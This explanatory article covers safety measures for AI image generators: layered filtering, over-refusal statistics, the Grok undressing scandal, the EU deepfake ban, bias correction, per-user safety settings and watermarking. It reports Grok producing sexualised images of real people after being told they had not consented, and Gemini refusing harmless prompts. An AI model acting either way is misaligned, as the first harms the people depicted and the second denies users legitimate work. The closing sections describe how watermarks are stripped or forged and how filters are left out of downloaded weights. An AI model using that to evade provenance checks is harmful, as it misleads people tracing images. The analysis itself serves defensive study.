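2. A second model, which reads both text and pictures, examines the prompt together with any uploaded photograph. "Put her in a bikini" may be harmless with a cartoon character and harmful with a photograph of a colleague.
3. The image model generates the picture.
4. The second model examines the result and can block it before the user sees it.
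5. Automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse afterwards, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

A system can also rewrite a harmful request into a safe one instead of refusing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) measured the effect with 3,112 prompts written to produce forbidden pictures. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the generated pictures broke the policy, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which OpenAI had trained to turn such requests into safe versions.

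The filters then caught 96.1% of the forbidden pictures in the ordinary mode but only 87.5% in the thinking mode, perhaps because those still produced after the rewriting were harder to recognise. This lower catch rate nearly offset the benefit of the rewriting, and about 0.9% of all pictures in the ordinary mode and 0.8% in the thinking mode were forbidden but undetected.

Checking both the prompt and the picture helps because the two checks often fail on different cases. In the ordinary mode, the picture check missed 87 of 685 forbidden pictures. The prompt check caught 60 of those 87 (69%), not far below the 77% it caught overall.

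The card for Images 2.5 gives results by type of harm. The table shows the results, in percentages, for one of its two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, on prompts that OpenAI again designed to break its policy.

| Type of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
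| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Abuse | 72.9 | 25.4 | 1.69 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| All types | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

Blocking provides nearly all the protection for sexual prompts, while for most other types the system usually produces something acceptable. In the same test, the overall rate of unsafe pictures was 1.64% for Images 2.0, but OpenAI says that none of the reductions in this rate was statistically significant. The rate is almost double the one in Images 2.0's own card, so the result depends a good deal on which prompts and graders a company uses. OpenAI has since published a card for version 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page.

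Some of the harms on these lists are less obvious than nudity or gore. While testing Images 2.0, OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to check pictures such as infographics about dangerous substances. The expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they might help a novice, so the company now applies a separate biological policy to all of its image models' inputs and outputs.

### Blocking harmless requests

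Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter blocks many harmless ones. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of these stops 4,750 and misses 250. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000, it blocks 9,950 harmless requests. Only about 32% of its 14,700 blocks are then correct.

A second filter can reduce one type of error while increasing the other. In the table, both filters are assumed to have the same error rates and to make mistakes independently of each other.

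| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 250 | 9,950 | 32% |
| Block if either filter objects | 13 | 19,800 | 20% |
| Block only if both object | 488 | 100 | 98% |

OpenAI's system uses the "either" rule, which suits a company that worries more about producing a harmful picture than about annoying a customer. The Next Web reports OpenAI's unaudited figure of more than 3 billion images a week. At that volume, the single filter in the example would miss 750,000 harmful requests a week and block almost 30 million harmless ones.

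Over-refusal means blocking or spoiling a harmless request, and there are far fewer published measurements of it than of harmful output. Neither of OpenAI's cards gives an over-refusal rate for ordinary requests. Their test prompts are all meant to break the rules, so a service that refused everything would appear perfectly safe.

The false positive rate can be far higher than the 1% assumed in the example when a category is hard to detect. Creţu and colleagues built a detector of children for cleaning training data. It used only the pictures, and wrongly flagged 10.9% of those that showed people but no children. At that rate, the service in the example would block about 108,000 harmless requests, though a company wouldn't necessarily use such a detector on its own.

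Filters also affect some users more than others. A medical teacher who needs accurate anatomy will run into a nudity filter far more often than someone who draws landscapes, so a service can have a low average rate of blocked requests and still be useless for some professions.

### Grok in January 2026

Filters can only enforce the policy a company chooses. In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit any posted picture by asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Many asked it to undress people. Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January, according to its report, carried by Aaj TV as *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026). Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more.

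The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 appearing to show children. Given sampling error alone, the estimate for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

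The campaign group's broad definition includes photorealistic people in swimwear or underwear. The group didn't see the prompts or original pictures, so it couldn't estimate how many images lacked the subject's consent. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) restates the estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than the data support.

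For a separate analysis, reproduced in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January. It used one model to identify women and the other to identify sexual content, and journalists checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports a result of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two counts differ in method and scope, but both are in the millions.

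X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*, X blocked everyone from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis. It also stopped users from creating pictures of real people in underwear, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal.

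Reuters then tested whether the restrictions worked. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters describe giving the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asking for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often added that the person hadn't consented. NDTV's *Grok Creates Sexualised Images Even When Told Subjects Don't Consent* carries the results of two rounds, both run after X had announced its changes:

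| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised pictures produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten, and Reuters couldn't tell whether the company had altered anything. The change on X was clearer, because Grok's public account no longer produced the earlier flood of images.

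In the first round, the reporters had warned Grok in 31 of the 45 successful cases that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that the colleague in the photograph had been abused as a child, and Grok still produced two more pictures of him. Across both rounds, Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven replies, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. In the other unsuccessful attempts, it returned an error message, did not respond or produced pictures of somebody else.

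ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts every time. Rival companies were already blocking these requests, so it is hard to blame the technology.

International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a June investigation that found explicit generated material still on the platform. In October, CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reported that the company had stopped British users of the standalone chatbot from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content. By then the British regulator, Ofcom, had gathered most of its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken its legal duties.

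On 23 November, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under consumer protection law. Virginia alleges that Grok's published instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning a child. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) also reports the allegation that the paid-only restriction merely made the abuse profitable. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics and that the people who create such material should face prosecution. It has also sued some users. The courts have not yet ruled on the states' claims.

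### The EU ban on intimate deepfakes

The scandal also led to a new prohibition in the EU's AI Act. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a law firm's explanation, divides it into two parts. The first covers systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It excludes cartoon-like pictures, as well as edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. The second covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

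An app sold for undressing people plainly falls under the ban, because that is its purpose. A general-purpose image generator falls under it only if two further conditions hold:

- The forbidden output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of the system's design or features, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent that output and correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

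So the ability to draw a nude body isn't enough on its own. According to the law's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), adequate safeguards reflect the state of the art and demonstrably prevent forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely. Examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering output, restricting use, detecting abuse, and removing material after a complaint. William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on contract terms alone.

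The two conditions are difficult to apply in some cases. For example, someone who downloads a model can usually leave out its filter, and the provider may dispute whether this counts as a significant technical modification. If it doesn't, the provider may also need to build protection into the weights, through methods such as concept erasure.

The ban also seems narrower than the scandal that prompted it. Many of the Grok pictures put women in ordinary bikinis, and such pictures need not expose intimate parts or show sexual activity. Pictures of women in transparent clothing are more likely to fall under the ban. Reuters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok didn't produce them, so a system could fail Reuters' test and still arguably comply with the ban.

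Businesses that use someone else's system break the ban only if they use it to generate or alter forbidden material, and accidental output doesn't count. The AI Act doesn't place these duties on private individuals acting for purely personal reasons, so national criminal law governs most of what they do.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces a fine of at most €700,000.

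Draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027. The European Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited practices date from February 2025, before the two new parts were added, so the recitals are an important source for now.

Enforcement has also begun to reach companies that distribute such tools. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta for information under the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law, since the Digital Services Act already required large platforms to deal with systemic risks. The Commission opened its investigation of X under that act in January. The new ban goes further by applying to the tool before anyone has posted a picture, but it will also depend on regulators being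 willing to enforce it.

### Demographic bias and its correction

Almost everyone agrees that an image generator shouldn't make fake nude images of strangers, but people agree far less about what it should draw when asked for "a doctor". Without correction, it tends to copy or exaggerate the gender imbalance in its training images.

The bias shows up only across many pictures, since a single picture of a male doctor is a good answer to the prompt. If men and women were equally likely, a set of ten would contain nine or more men about 1% of the time, so a user who gets such a set has some reason to suspect bias. The filters described above examine one picture at a time, so they can't detect this bias.

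Developers can correct demographic imbalances in generated images in several ways. The simplest is to have a language model add words such as "female" or "South Asian" to some prompts that don't specify a person's gender or ethnicity. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) mentions two others: adjusting attention in the parts of the picture associated with the bias, and fine-tuning the model towards a chosen distribution. For example, if a classifier labels 18 of 20 generated doctors as men and the target is half, fine-tuning would push eight of those 18 pictures towards women and leave the rest roughly unchanged. The result depends on the classifier guessing gender from appearance, which is crude and can be wrong.

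Somebody also has to choose what share of the doctors in generated pictures should be women. An equal split would show the profession as many people want it to be, while the actual share differs between countries and specialities. A school poster meant to encourage girls needs a different picture from a report on unequal hiring. If nobody makes a correction, the training pictures determine the share, so that isn't neutral either.

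Google ran into the opposite problem in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot drew Black and Asian people in German uniforms when users asked for soldiers from 1943, and it showed some of the American founders as people of colour. After widespread criticism, Google suspended Gemini's images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president responsible, said the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts. Google began to restore the feature that August, at first for paying users.

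The first of those failures came from treating every prompt as if it left the person's appearance open. "A doctor" does leave it open, but for "a German soldier in 1943", historical facts that the prompt doesn't state mostly determine it. A correction therefore needs world knowledge, and it has to allow for users who deliberately depart from history, for example in designs for a play with a mixed cast.

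The episode shows that one rule applied to every prompt fails on some of them. It doesn't show that correcting bias is a mistake, although some critics concluded that it does. A safer default might vary people's appearance only when neither the prompt nor the facts determine it, and follow the user whenever they specify it.

### Different standards for different places

Cultures disagree about harm as well as about representation. A picture of a woman in a bikini is ordinary advertising in some countries and indecent in others. X addressed part of this by applying stricter rules in countries where the law required them. This followed local law, but it gave the person in the photograph less protection if the user lived in a more permissive country.

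A single global policy also has to favour one view of what counts as harm. The Images 2.5 card lists religious figures and religious satire among the subjects that OpenAI wants to guard against. Many believers would welcome that, while a cartoonist in a country with a long tradition of mocking religion might call it censorship. A filter's measured error rate depends on which policy is chosen, because blocking a cartoon counts as a success under one policy and over-refusal under another.

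### Safety settings for each user

Lei and colleagues propose letting the limits vary with the user. Their method, Personalized Safety Alignment, starts with a dataset called Sage of 44,100 preference pairs for 1,000 simulated users. They built it in three steps:

1. They chose attributes for each imaginary user, including age, gender, religion and health, and had the language model GPT-4.1-mini infer which kinds of content that user would accept.
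2. For each sensitive concept, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a safe version of it, and an image model drew both.
3. For the harmful prompt, they labelled the safe picture as preferred if the user's profile banned the concept and the harmful picture as preferred if the profile allowed it. For the safe prompt, the safe picture always won.

They then trained an adapter that works like IP-Adapter, except that its second set of attention layers takes a description of the user instead of a reference picture. It uses the Diffusion-DPO training loss, with the user's profile as an extra input. Each user needs only 16 KB of storage, and generation takes about 6% longer.

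The table gives results for the generator SDXL. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of pictures that automatic classifiers flagged as inappropriate, on prompts from Sage and from I2P.

| Version of SDXL | Flagged, Sage | Flagged, I2P | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.0 | 31.2 | 5.90 | 36.04 |
| UCE | 58.8 | 34.0 | 5.80 | 35.94 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.5 | 29.6 | 5.37 | 36.13 |
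| Personalised, most permissive profile | 39.0 | 18.3 | 6.05 | 36.36 |
| Personalised, strictest profile | 9.6 | 5.1 | 5.51 | 34.30 |

The strictest profile suppresses far more content than the fixed methods, but its images look somewhat worse and follow the prompt less closely. UCE, which removed most nudity in an earlier test, does nothing useful here, probably because Sage covers many kinds of content besides nudity.

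Lei and colleagues attribute the permissive profile's better-looking pictures to the removal of excessive restrictions, but a likelier reason is that training on Sage's pictures improved the model's general style. Their explanation doesn't fit the table, where the unedited model, which had none of this safety training, produces more flagged pictures and gets a lower aesthetic score than the permissive profile.

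They also had a judge decide whether each picture respected its user's limits. The personalised model passed 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, which had a language model rewrite prompts for SafetyDPO. For users absent from the training data, the figures were 65.2% and 54.4%. By this measure, about a third of the personalised model's pictures still broke their user's limits. The rewriting method also tended to remove sensitive content even for users who had allowed it, a form of over-refusal.

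The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, the same model that had inferred the users' preferences. Lei and colleagues checked both the preferences and the verdicts against human annotators and found good agreement. But the users were imaginary, and nobody has asked real people, who may be inconsistent or change their minds, whether the settings suit them.

Inferring limits from someone's religion or mental health could also lead to stereotyping. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the pass rate was 51.2% with only an explicit list of banned and allowed categories, 38.4% with only the user's personal attributes, and 64.3% with both. Lei and colleagues recommend that real products rely mainly on settings users choose themselves, which seems wise even if it loses some of the gain from adding personal attributes.

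A more serious objection is that some limits protect people other than the user. A viewer who doesn't mind gore can reasonably switch off a gore filter, because the user sees the picture, but a victim of harassment has no say in the user's settings. Yet Sage includes hate, harassment and propaganda among its seven adjustable categories, alongside violence, self-harm, sexuality and shocking content. Only the limits on illegal content, intellectual property infringement and political content are fixed for everyone.

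Lei and colleagues propose a "universal safety floor" for objectively harmful material, such as child sexual abuse imagery. That floor would have to be much higher to protect third parties. The colleague in Reuters' test was an adult shown in a bikini, so his picture would seem fairly mild on a scale based on the user's own tolerance.

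## Hiding a detectable signal in the image

Developers can add a watermark, a signal hidden in the image itself that a detector can read. Filters and safety settings act before a picture leaves the service, whereas a watermark can help someone who comes across the picture later find out where it came from. Many watermarks also carry a payload, a string of bits that can identify the model or the customer. If the detector finds no watermark, the picture may still be machine-made, because many generators don't add one.

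### What a watermark has to do

A useful watermark has to meet four demands:

- People shouldn't notice it.
- A detector should still find it after ordinary edits such as compression, cropping and resizing.
- The detector should rarely find it in pictures that don't carry it.
- Nobody else should be able to put it on a picture of their choice.

These demands conflict with one another and with a larger payload, because people notice when a program changes a picture too much. Suppose a program marks 250,000 pixels by shifting the brightness of each one up or down by one level, in a secret pattern. The picture's own detail varies by about 50 levels, which hides the shift in any single pixel, but the detector can find it by averaging over many. If the program spreads each bit over n pixels, the detector misreads a bit with probability Φ(−√n/50), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

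With 25 bits, each bit gets 10,000 pixels and the detector misreads 2.3% of the bits. With 100 bits, each gets 2,500 pixels and the error rate rises to 16%. Shifting the pixels by two levels brings the error rate back to 2.3% but makes the mark easier to see. Cropping away three quarters of the picture raises the error rate as much as quadrupling the payload. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call this the trade-off between robustness, quality and payload in *SynthID-Image*.

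Robustness can also conflict with resistance to forgery. A detector that accepts a mark after heavy changes to the image may also accept it after someone has replaced the content.

### Marking the finished picture

SynthID-Image is the watermark that Google adds to its generated pictures. It works after generation, with two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and a payload and outputs a nearly identical marked picture. The decoder takes any picture and outputs a score for the presence of a mark, along with a guess at each bit. Google DeepMind trains the two together:

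1. The program takes a picture x and a random payload c.
2. The encoder f adds the mark.
3. The program applies a random edit τ, such as compression or rotation.
4. The decoder g reads the edited picture, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its errors.

The objective for the payload is to minimise

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c) ], subject to d(x, f(x, c)) ≤ ε

where ℓ measures the errors in the bits, d is the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, and ε is the most that Google allows. A separate objective trains the decoder to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, so a platform can check for a mark without reading the payload.

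Gowal and colleagues chose this design mainly because it doesn't depend on the generator. Google can use one mark for all its models and tell the models apart by payload, instead of running a different detector for each model and version. However, the encoder always changes the pixels slightly and adds some time after each picture, which the team aims to keep below 10% of the generation time.

### Marking through the decoder's weights

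Most current generators finish by decoding a latent into pixels, and a developer can train that last network to add the mark itself. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, describes this approach as adapting a generator so that all its output carries a watermark. His method, Stable Signature, dates from 2023 and has three steps:

1. The developer trains an encoder and a reader together, much as for SynthID-Image, then keeps only the reader.
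2. The developer chooses a fixed payload m, typically of 48 bits.
3. The program fine-tunes the generator's latent-to-pixel decoder until the reader finds m in every picture it produces.

In simplified form, the loss is

L = ℓ(R(D_m(z)), m) + λ·d(D_m(z), D(z))

where z is a latent, R the reader, D the original decoder and D_m the version in training. The first term is small when the reader finds the right bits, and the second keeps the new decoder's pictures close to the original's. The denoising network doesn't change, and generation takes no longer than before.

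Each decoder carries only one payload, so a company that wanted to mark each customer's pictures differently would need a separate decoder for each customer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Semantic Prompts* by training the denoising network to respond to special words that the service adds to the prompt. These words encode a 48-bit message, so the service can change the payload with each request.

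### Marking the starting noise

Another group of methods puts a pattern in the starting noise, which the generator then turns into a picture in the usual way. These methods don't change the weights or edit the pixels directly.

Tree-Ring (2023) writes rings into the Fourier transform of the starting noise, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. Rotating the picture leaves the rings roughly where they were. To test a picture, the detector recovers its starting noise and measures how closely the rings match the stored pattern. In *CSGuard*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that the rings push the noise away from the normal distribution that the generator is designed for.

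Gaussian Shading (2024) avoids this by using only the signs of the noise. Each number in ordinary noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. The program makes many copies of each payload bit, encrypts the copies with a secret key so that they look random, and draws a positive number for each 1 and a negative number for each 0. A latent of 16,384 numbers can hold 256 bits with 64 copies of each. The detector recovers the signs, decrypts them and takes a majority vote for each bit. Even if 30% of the recovered signs are wrong, with independent errors, fewer than one bit in 1,000 is wrong after the vote.

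Both methods reuse a fixed pattern across pictures. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains that averaging many marked pictures can therefore expose this pattern. The PRC watermark, named after the pseudorandom code it uses, draws new signs for every picture. The signs look random without the key, which is a list of hidden relationships between them, for example that the signs at positions 12, 407 and 9,315 multiply to +1.

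Suppose the key contains 1,000 such groups of three. An unmarked picture satisfies about 500 of them by chance, give or take 16. A marked picture satisfies all of them at first. If each sign has a 10% chance of flipping before the detector reads it, the signs in a group still multiply to +1 with probability (1 + 0.8³)/2 = 0.756. The detector counts about 756 satisfied groups, far more than chance would produce.

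Cryptographers call such a mark undetectable, although the key holder can detect it. The term has an exact meaning. Give someone without the key access to a service that returns either marked or unmarked pictures, and let them submit as many prompts as a realistic amount of computing allows. The mark is undetectable if

| Pr[says "marked" | marked pictures] − Pr[says "marked" | unmarked pictures] |

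is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. The definition also protects picture quality, since a loss that anyone could measure would give the mark away. The guarantee depends on the assumption that nobody can find the hidden relationships efficiently.

### Running the generator backwards

To read any of these noise-based marks, the detector has to recover the picture's starting noise. It does this by encoding the picture as a latent and reversing the denoising steps, a procedure called inversion. It doesn't have the prompt, so it uses an empty one.

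The detector can reverse the earlier denoising step, which took a value from 0.5 to 0.732 (at α = 0.96 and σ = 0.28). It starts from 0.732, where the network might predict noise of −0.28. The clean estimate is then (0.732 + 0.28 × 0.28)/0.96 = 0.844. Remixing this estimate with the predicted noise at the previous, higher noise level (α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6) gives 0.507.

The result isn't exactly 0.5, because the network's estimate came from a slightly different array. These errors add up over many steps, and they grow if someone has compressed the picture or if the detector uses a different model from the one that generated the picture. But the sign is still positive, and Gaussian Shading and the PRC watermark need only the sign.

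Inversion works only if the sampler is deterministic. Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, and the detector cannot recover that noise. Inversion is also slow, because it runs the denoising network many times for each picture. Gowal and colleagues expect platforms to check pictures far more often than generators make them, so a slow detector is a serious drawback for a company like Google.

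### When the weights are public

Like a safety filter, a mark is easy to leave out of a downloaded model unless the developer has built it into the weights.

| Method | Where the mark enters | What a detector needs | If the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Image | The finished pixels | The trained decoder | The user can leave out the marking step |
| Stable Signature | The weights of the latent-to-pixel decoder | The trained reader | The mark remains unless the user replaces or retrains that decoder |
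| Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading, PRC | The starting noise | A diffusion model to run backwards, and the key or pattern | The user can start from ordinary noise |

Only Stable Signature gives any protection here, and it works better against careless users than determined ones. A user can swap in an unmarked decoder for the same latents if one is available, and further fine-tuning may also weaken the mark.

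Publishing the watermarking networks is a separate risk. Gowal and colleagues note that open access to the networks makes watermarks particularly easy to remove, and that forged watermarks then become the more important concern. Publication may also help attackers target private versions from the same family.

### How many matches are enough

A detector for a 48-bit mark compares the bits it reads with the expected payload. Edits to the picture can change some bits, so the detector has to accept fewer than 48 matches. Lowering the number of matches required catches more marked pictures but also flags more unmarked ones by mistake.

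If the bits read from an unmarked picture are like 48 fair coin flips, the probability of at least 41 matches is

P = Σ C(48, k)/2⁴⁸ for k from 41 to 48 = 87,825,941/281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 48 bits. A platform that checks a billion unmarked pictures would therefore get about 310 false alarms. The table shows the effect of lowering the threshold. The last column assumes that editing has left each bit of a marked picture with an 85% chance of being right.

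| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Marked pictures found |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 310 | 57% |
| 38 | 31,000 | 90% |
| 36 | 359,000 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold by five matches detects most of the missed watermarks but produces more than a thousand times as many false alarms. A false alarm can do harm, for instance by leading a newspaper to reject a genuine photograph.

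Tracing a picture to a customer requires even more care. If a service has given random 48-bit payloads to a million customers, an unmarked picture has about a 27% chance of matching at least one of them, even when a match requires at least 41 of the 48 bits to agree. A longer payload allows a stricter test, which makes false matches less likely.

The coin-flip assumption is also risky because, as Gowal and colleagues warn, it usually doesn't hold for real detectors. As an extreme example, suppose the 48 bits come in 24 pairs whose members always agree. A false alarm then requires at least 21 pairs to match the watermark, which happens with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. A billion unmarked pictures would produce about 139,000 false alarms instead of 310.

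Google's team instead compares each picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high)/(n + 1)

With 9,999 unmarked pictures, of which four score at least as high as the picture being tested, p is 5/10,000 = 0.0005. This method needs no assumption about the bits, but the unmarked pictures must resemble those the detector will be used on. The lowest possible p with n unmarked pictures is 1/(n + 1), so showing a false positive rate of one in a million takes at least 999,999 of them. The system can run the same comparison against marked pictures, and decline to give a verdict when neither comparison is conclusive.

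### Quality and robustness in tests

Google doesn't offer its internal watermark to other companies, so the published tests use SynthID-O, a version for partners that embeds 136 bits in a 512×512-pixel image.

To test how visible watermarks are, Gowal and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures in 25 categories, including pixel art, logos and black-and-white photographs, where a faint pattern is hard to hide. For each watermarking method, they collected 10,000 ratings, half of them on marked pictures. Raters saw one picture at a time and looked for visible faults. SynthID-O added the fewest faults, and StegaStamp, an academic method from 2020, added the most. Some methods that did well on automatic quality measures did badly with human raters.

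To test robustness, they watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit in six groups. They set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strongest edits. The table gives the percentage of watermarked photographs that the detectors found, rounded where the paper gives a narrow range. WAM and VideoSeal come from Meta, and TrustMark-Q comes from Adobe.

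| | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in bits | 136 | 32 | 256 | 100 | 100 |
| All edits, random strength | 99.98 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 78.8 | 72.5 |
| All edits, strongest | 99.7 | 83.4 | 76.8 | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Loss of image quality, strongest | 99.99 | 99.4 | 99.98 | 99.99 | 100 |
| Spatial changes, strongest | 99.97 | 76.0 | 51.7 | 25.8 | 15.6 |
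| Combined edits, strongest | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 21.5 | 27.5 |

The methods differ little when an edit only lowers image quality, but enormously when it moves pixels around. Resizing the photographs for the test made little difference to SynthID-O. When the team repeated the test at the photographs' original sizes, which average 469 by 387 pixels, SynthID-O still detected more than 97% of marks after the strongest edits.

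The comparison may favour SynthID-O because Google chose the edits and trains the system to withstand a wide range of them. A false positive rate of 0.1% is also high for large-scale use, since it means a million false alarms per billion unmarked pictures. The detection rates would presumably be lower at a stricter threshold.

Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. With edits of random strength, SynthID-O decoded 99.59% of bits correctly. If the errors were independent, all 136 bits would be correct in only 57% of images. The errors probably cluster in a few badly damaged images, so the share is likely to be higher. A real system would still need an error-correcting code, which uses some of the bits for redundancy.

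Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, measured how much of the payload survives particular edits. They marked 10,000 pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with random messages and calculated each method's capacity, the amount of information that each embedded bit can reliably carry. If the detector misreads a fraction q of the bits, the capacity is

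C = 1 + q·log₂q + (1 − q)·log₂(1 − q)

so a bit that is wrong half the time carries nothing.

| Edit | PixelSeal | VideoSeal | TrustMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Cropping, at a setting of 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

TrustMark does best under compression, but its message cannot be recovered after the crop. VideoSeal's capacity after cropping is 0.21, so a 256-bit mark could reliably carry only about 54 bits.

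Older watermarks, which hide the signal in a picture's frequencies without a neural network, often fail even under simple edits. Stability AI has used such marks. In a test with nine edits and equal numbers of marked and unmarked pictures, *Luminark* reports detection accuracy of about 58% for one of these methods and 65% for another, where guessing would give 50%. By contrast, *ONRW* (2026) claims that its own method reads more than 95% of the hidden bits correctly on average after edits that include cropping, JPEG compression and shrinking to 0.3 times the original size.

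*ALIEN* (Lei, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method with baseline marks from all three places in the process. The last two columns give detection confidence (maximum 1) with deterministic samplers and with samplers that add fresh noise.

| Method | FID | CLIP score | PSNR | Deterministic | Fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 24.31 | 0.3368 | – | – | – |
| StegaStamp | 24.56 | 0.3363 | 28.59 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
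| Stable Signature | 24.56 | 0.3367 | 29.09 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Tree-Ring | 24.63 | 0.3370 | 12.76 | 0.963 | 0.000 |
| Gaussian Shading | 24.42 | 0.3378 | – | 0.999 | 0.55–0.59 |

PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures how close the marked picture is to its unmarked version. Stable Signature's PSNR corresponds to a typical difference of 9 brightness levels out of 255, and Tree-Ring's to 59. Tree-Ring's difference is larger because changing the starting noise produces a different picture. The quality is similar, with FID and CLIP scores close to those of unmarked output. Gaussian Shading has no PSNR because its pictures have no unmarked version to compare them with.

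These averages can miss a loss of variety. Gowal and colleagues point out that watermarking methods built into generation can make a model's pictures less diverse, which is very hard to test for, and that a mark added afterwards can't reduce diversity.

### The limit on robustness

A watermark is harder to protect against deliberate removal than against ordinary editing because a generative model can produce a new picture with the same content instead of a damaged copy of the marked one (*What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking*, 2026).

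Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it, under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a picture is still a good answer to the prompt. They must also be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, repeated many times, can lead from one good picture to almost any other. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

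The second assumption is plausible for a prompt like "a dog on a beach", which has countless good answers, but less plausible for a prompt with only a few. The proof also doesn't rule out marks that survive ordinary edits, or marks that take a lot of work to remove. Google aims for the latter, and Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible.

### Forged marks

Forgery means placing a valid mark on a picture that the model didn't make. A forger could do this to blame a company or one of its customers for an abusive picture, or to make a genuine news photograph look machine-made.

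Marks in the starting noise are particularly easy to forge, because inversion needs no secret key. A forger with one marked picture and their own diffusion model can recover an approximate copy of the noise, including the mark. They can then generate new content from that noise (reprompting) or slightly alter an existing photograph so that it inverts to the same noise (imprinting). Making the mark undetectable doesn't prevent this, because the forger can copy it without recognising it.

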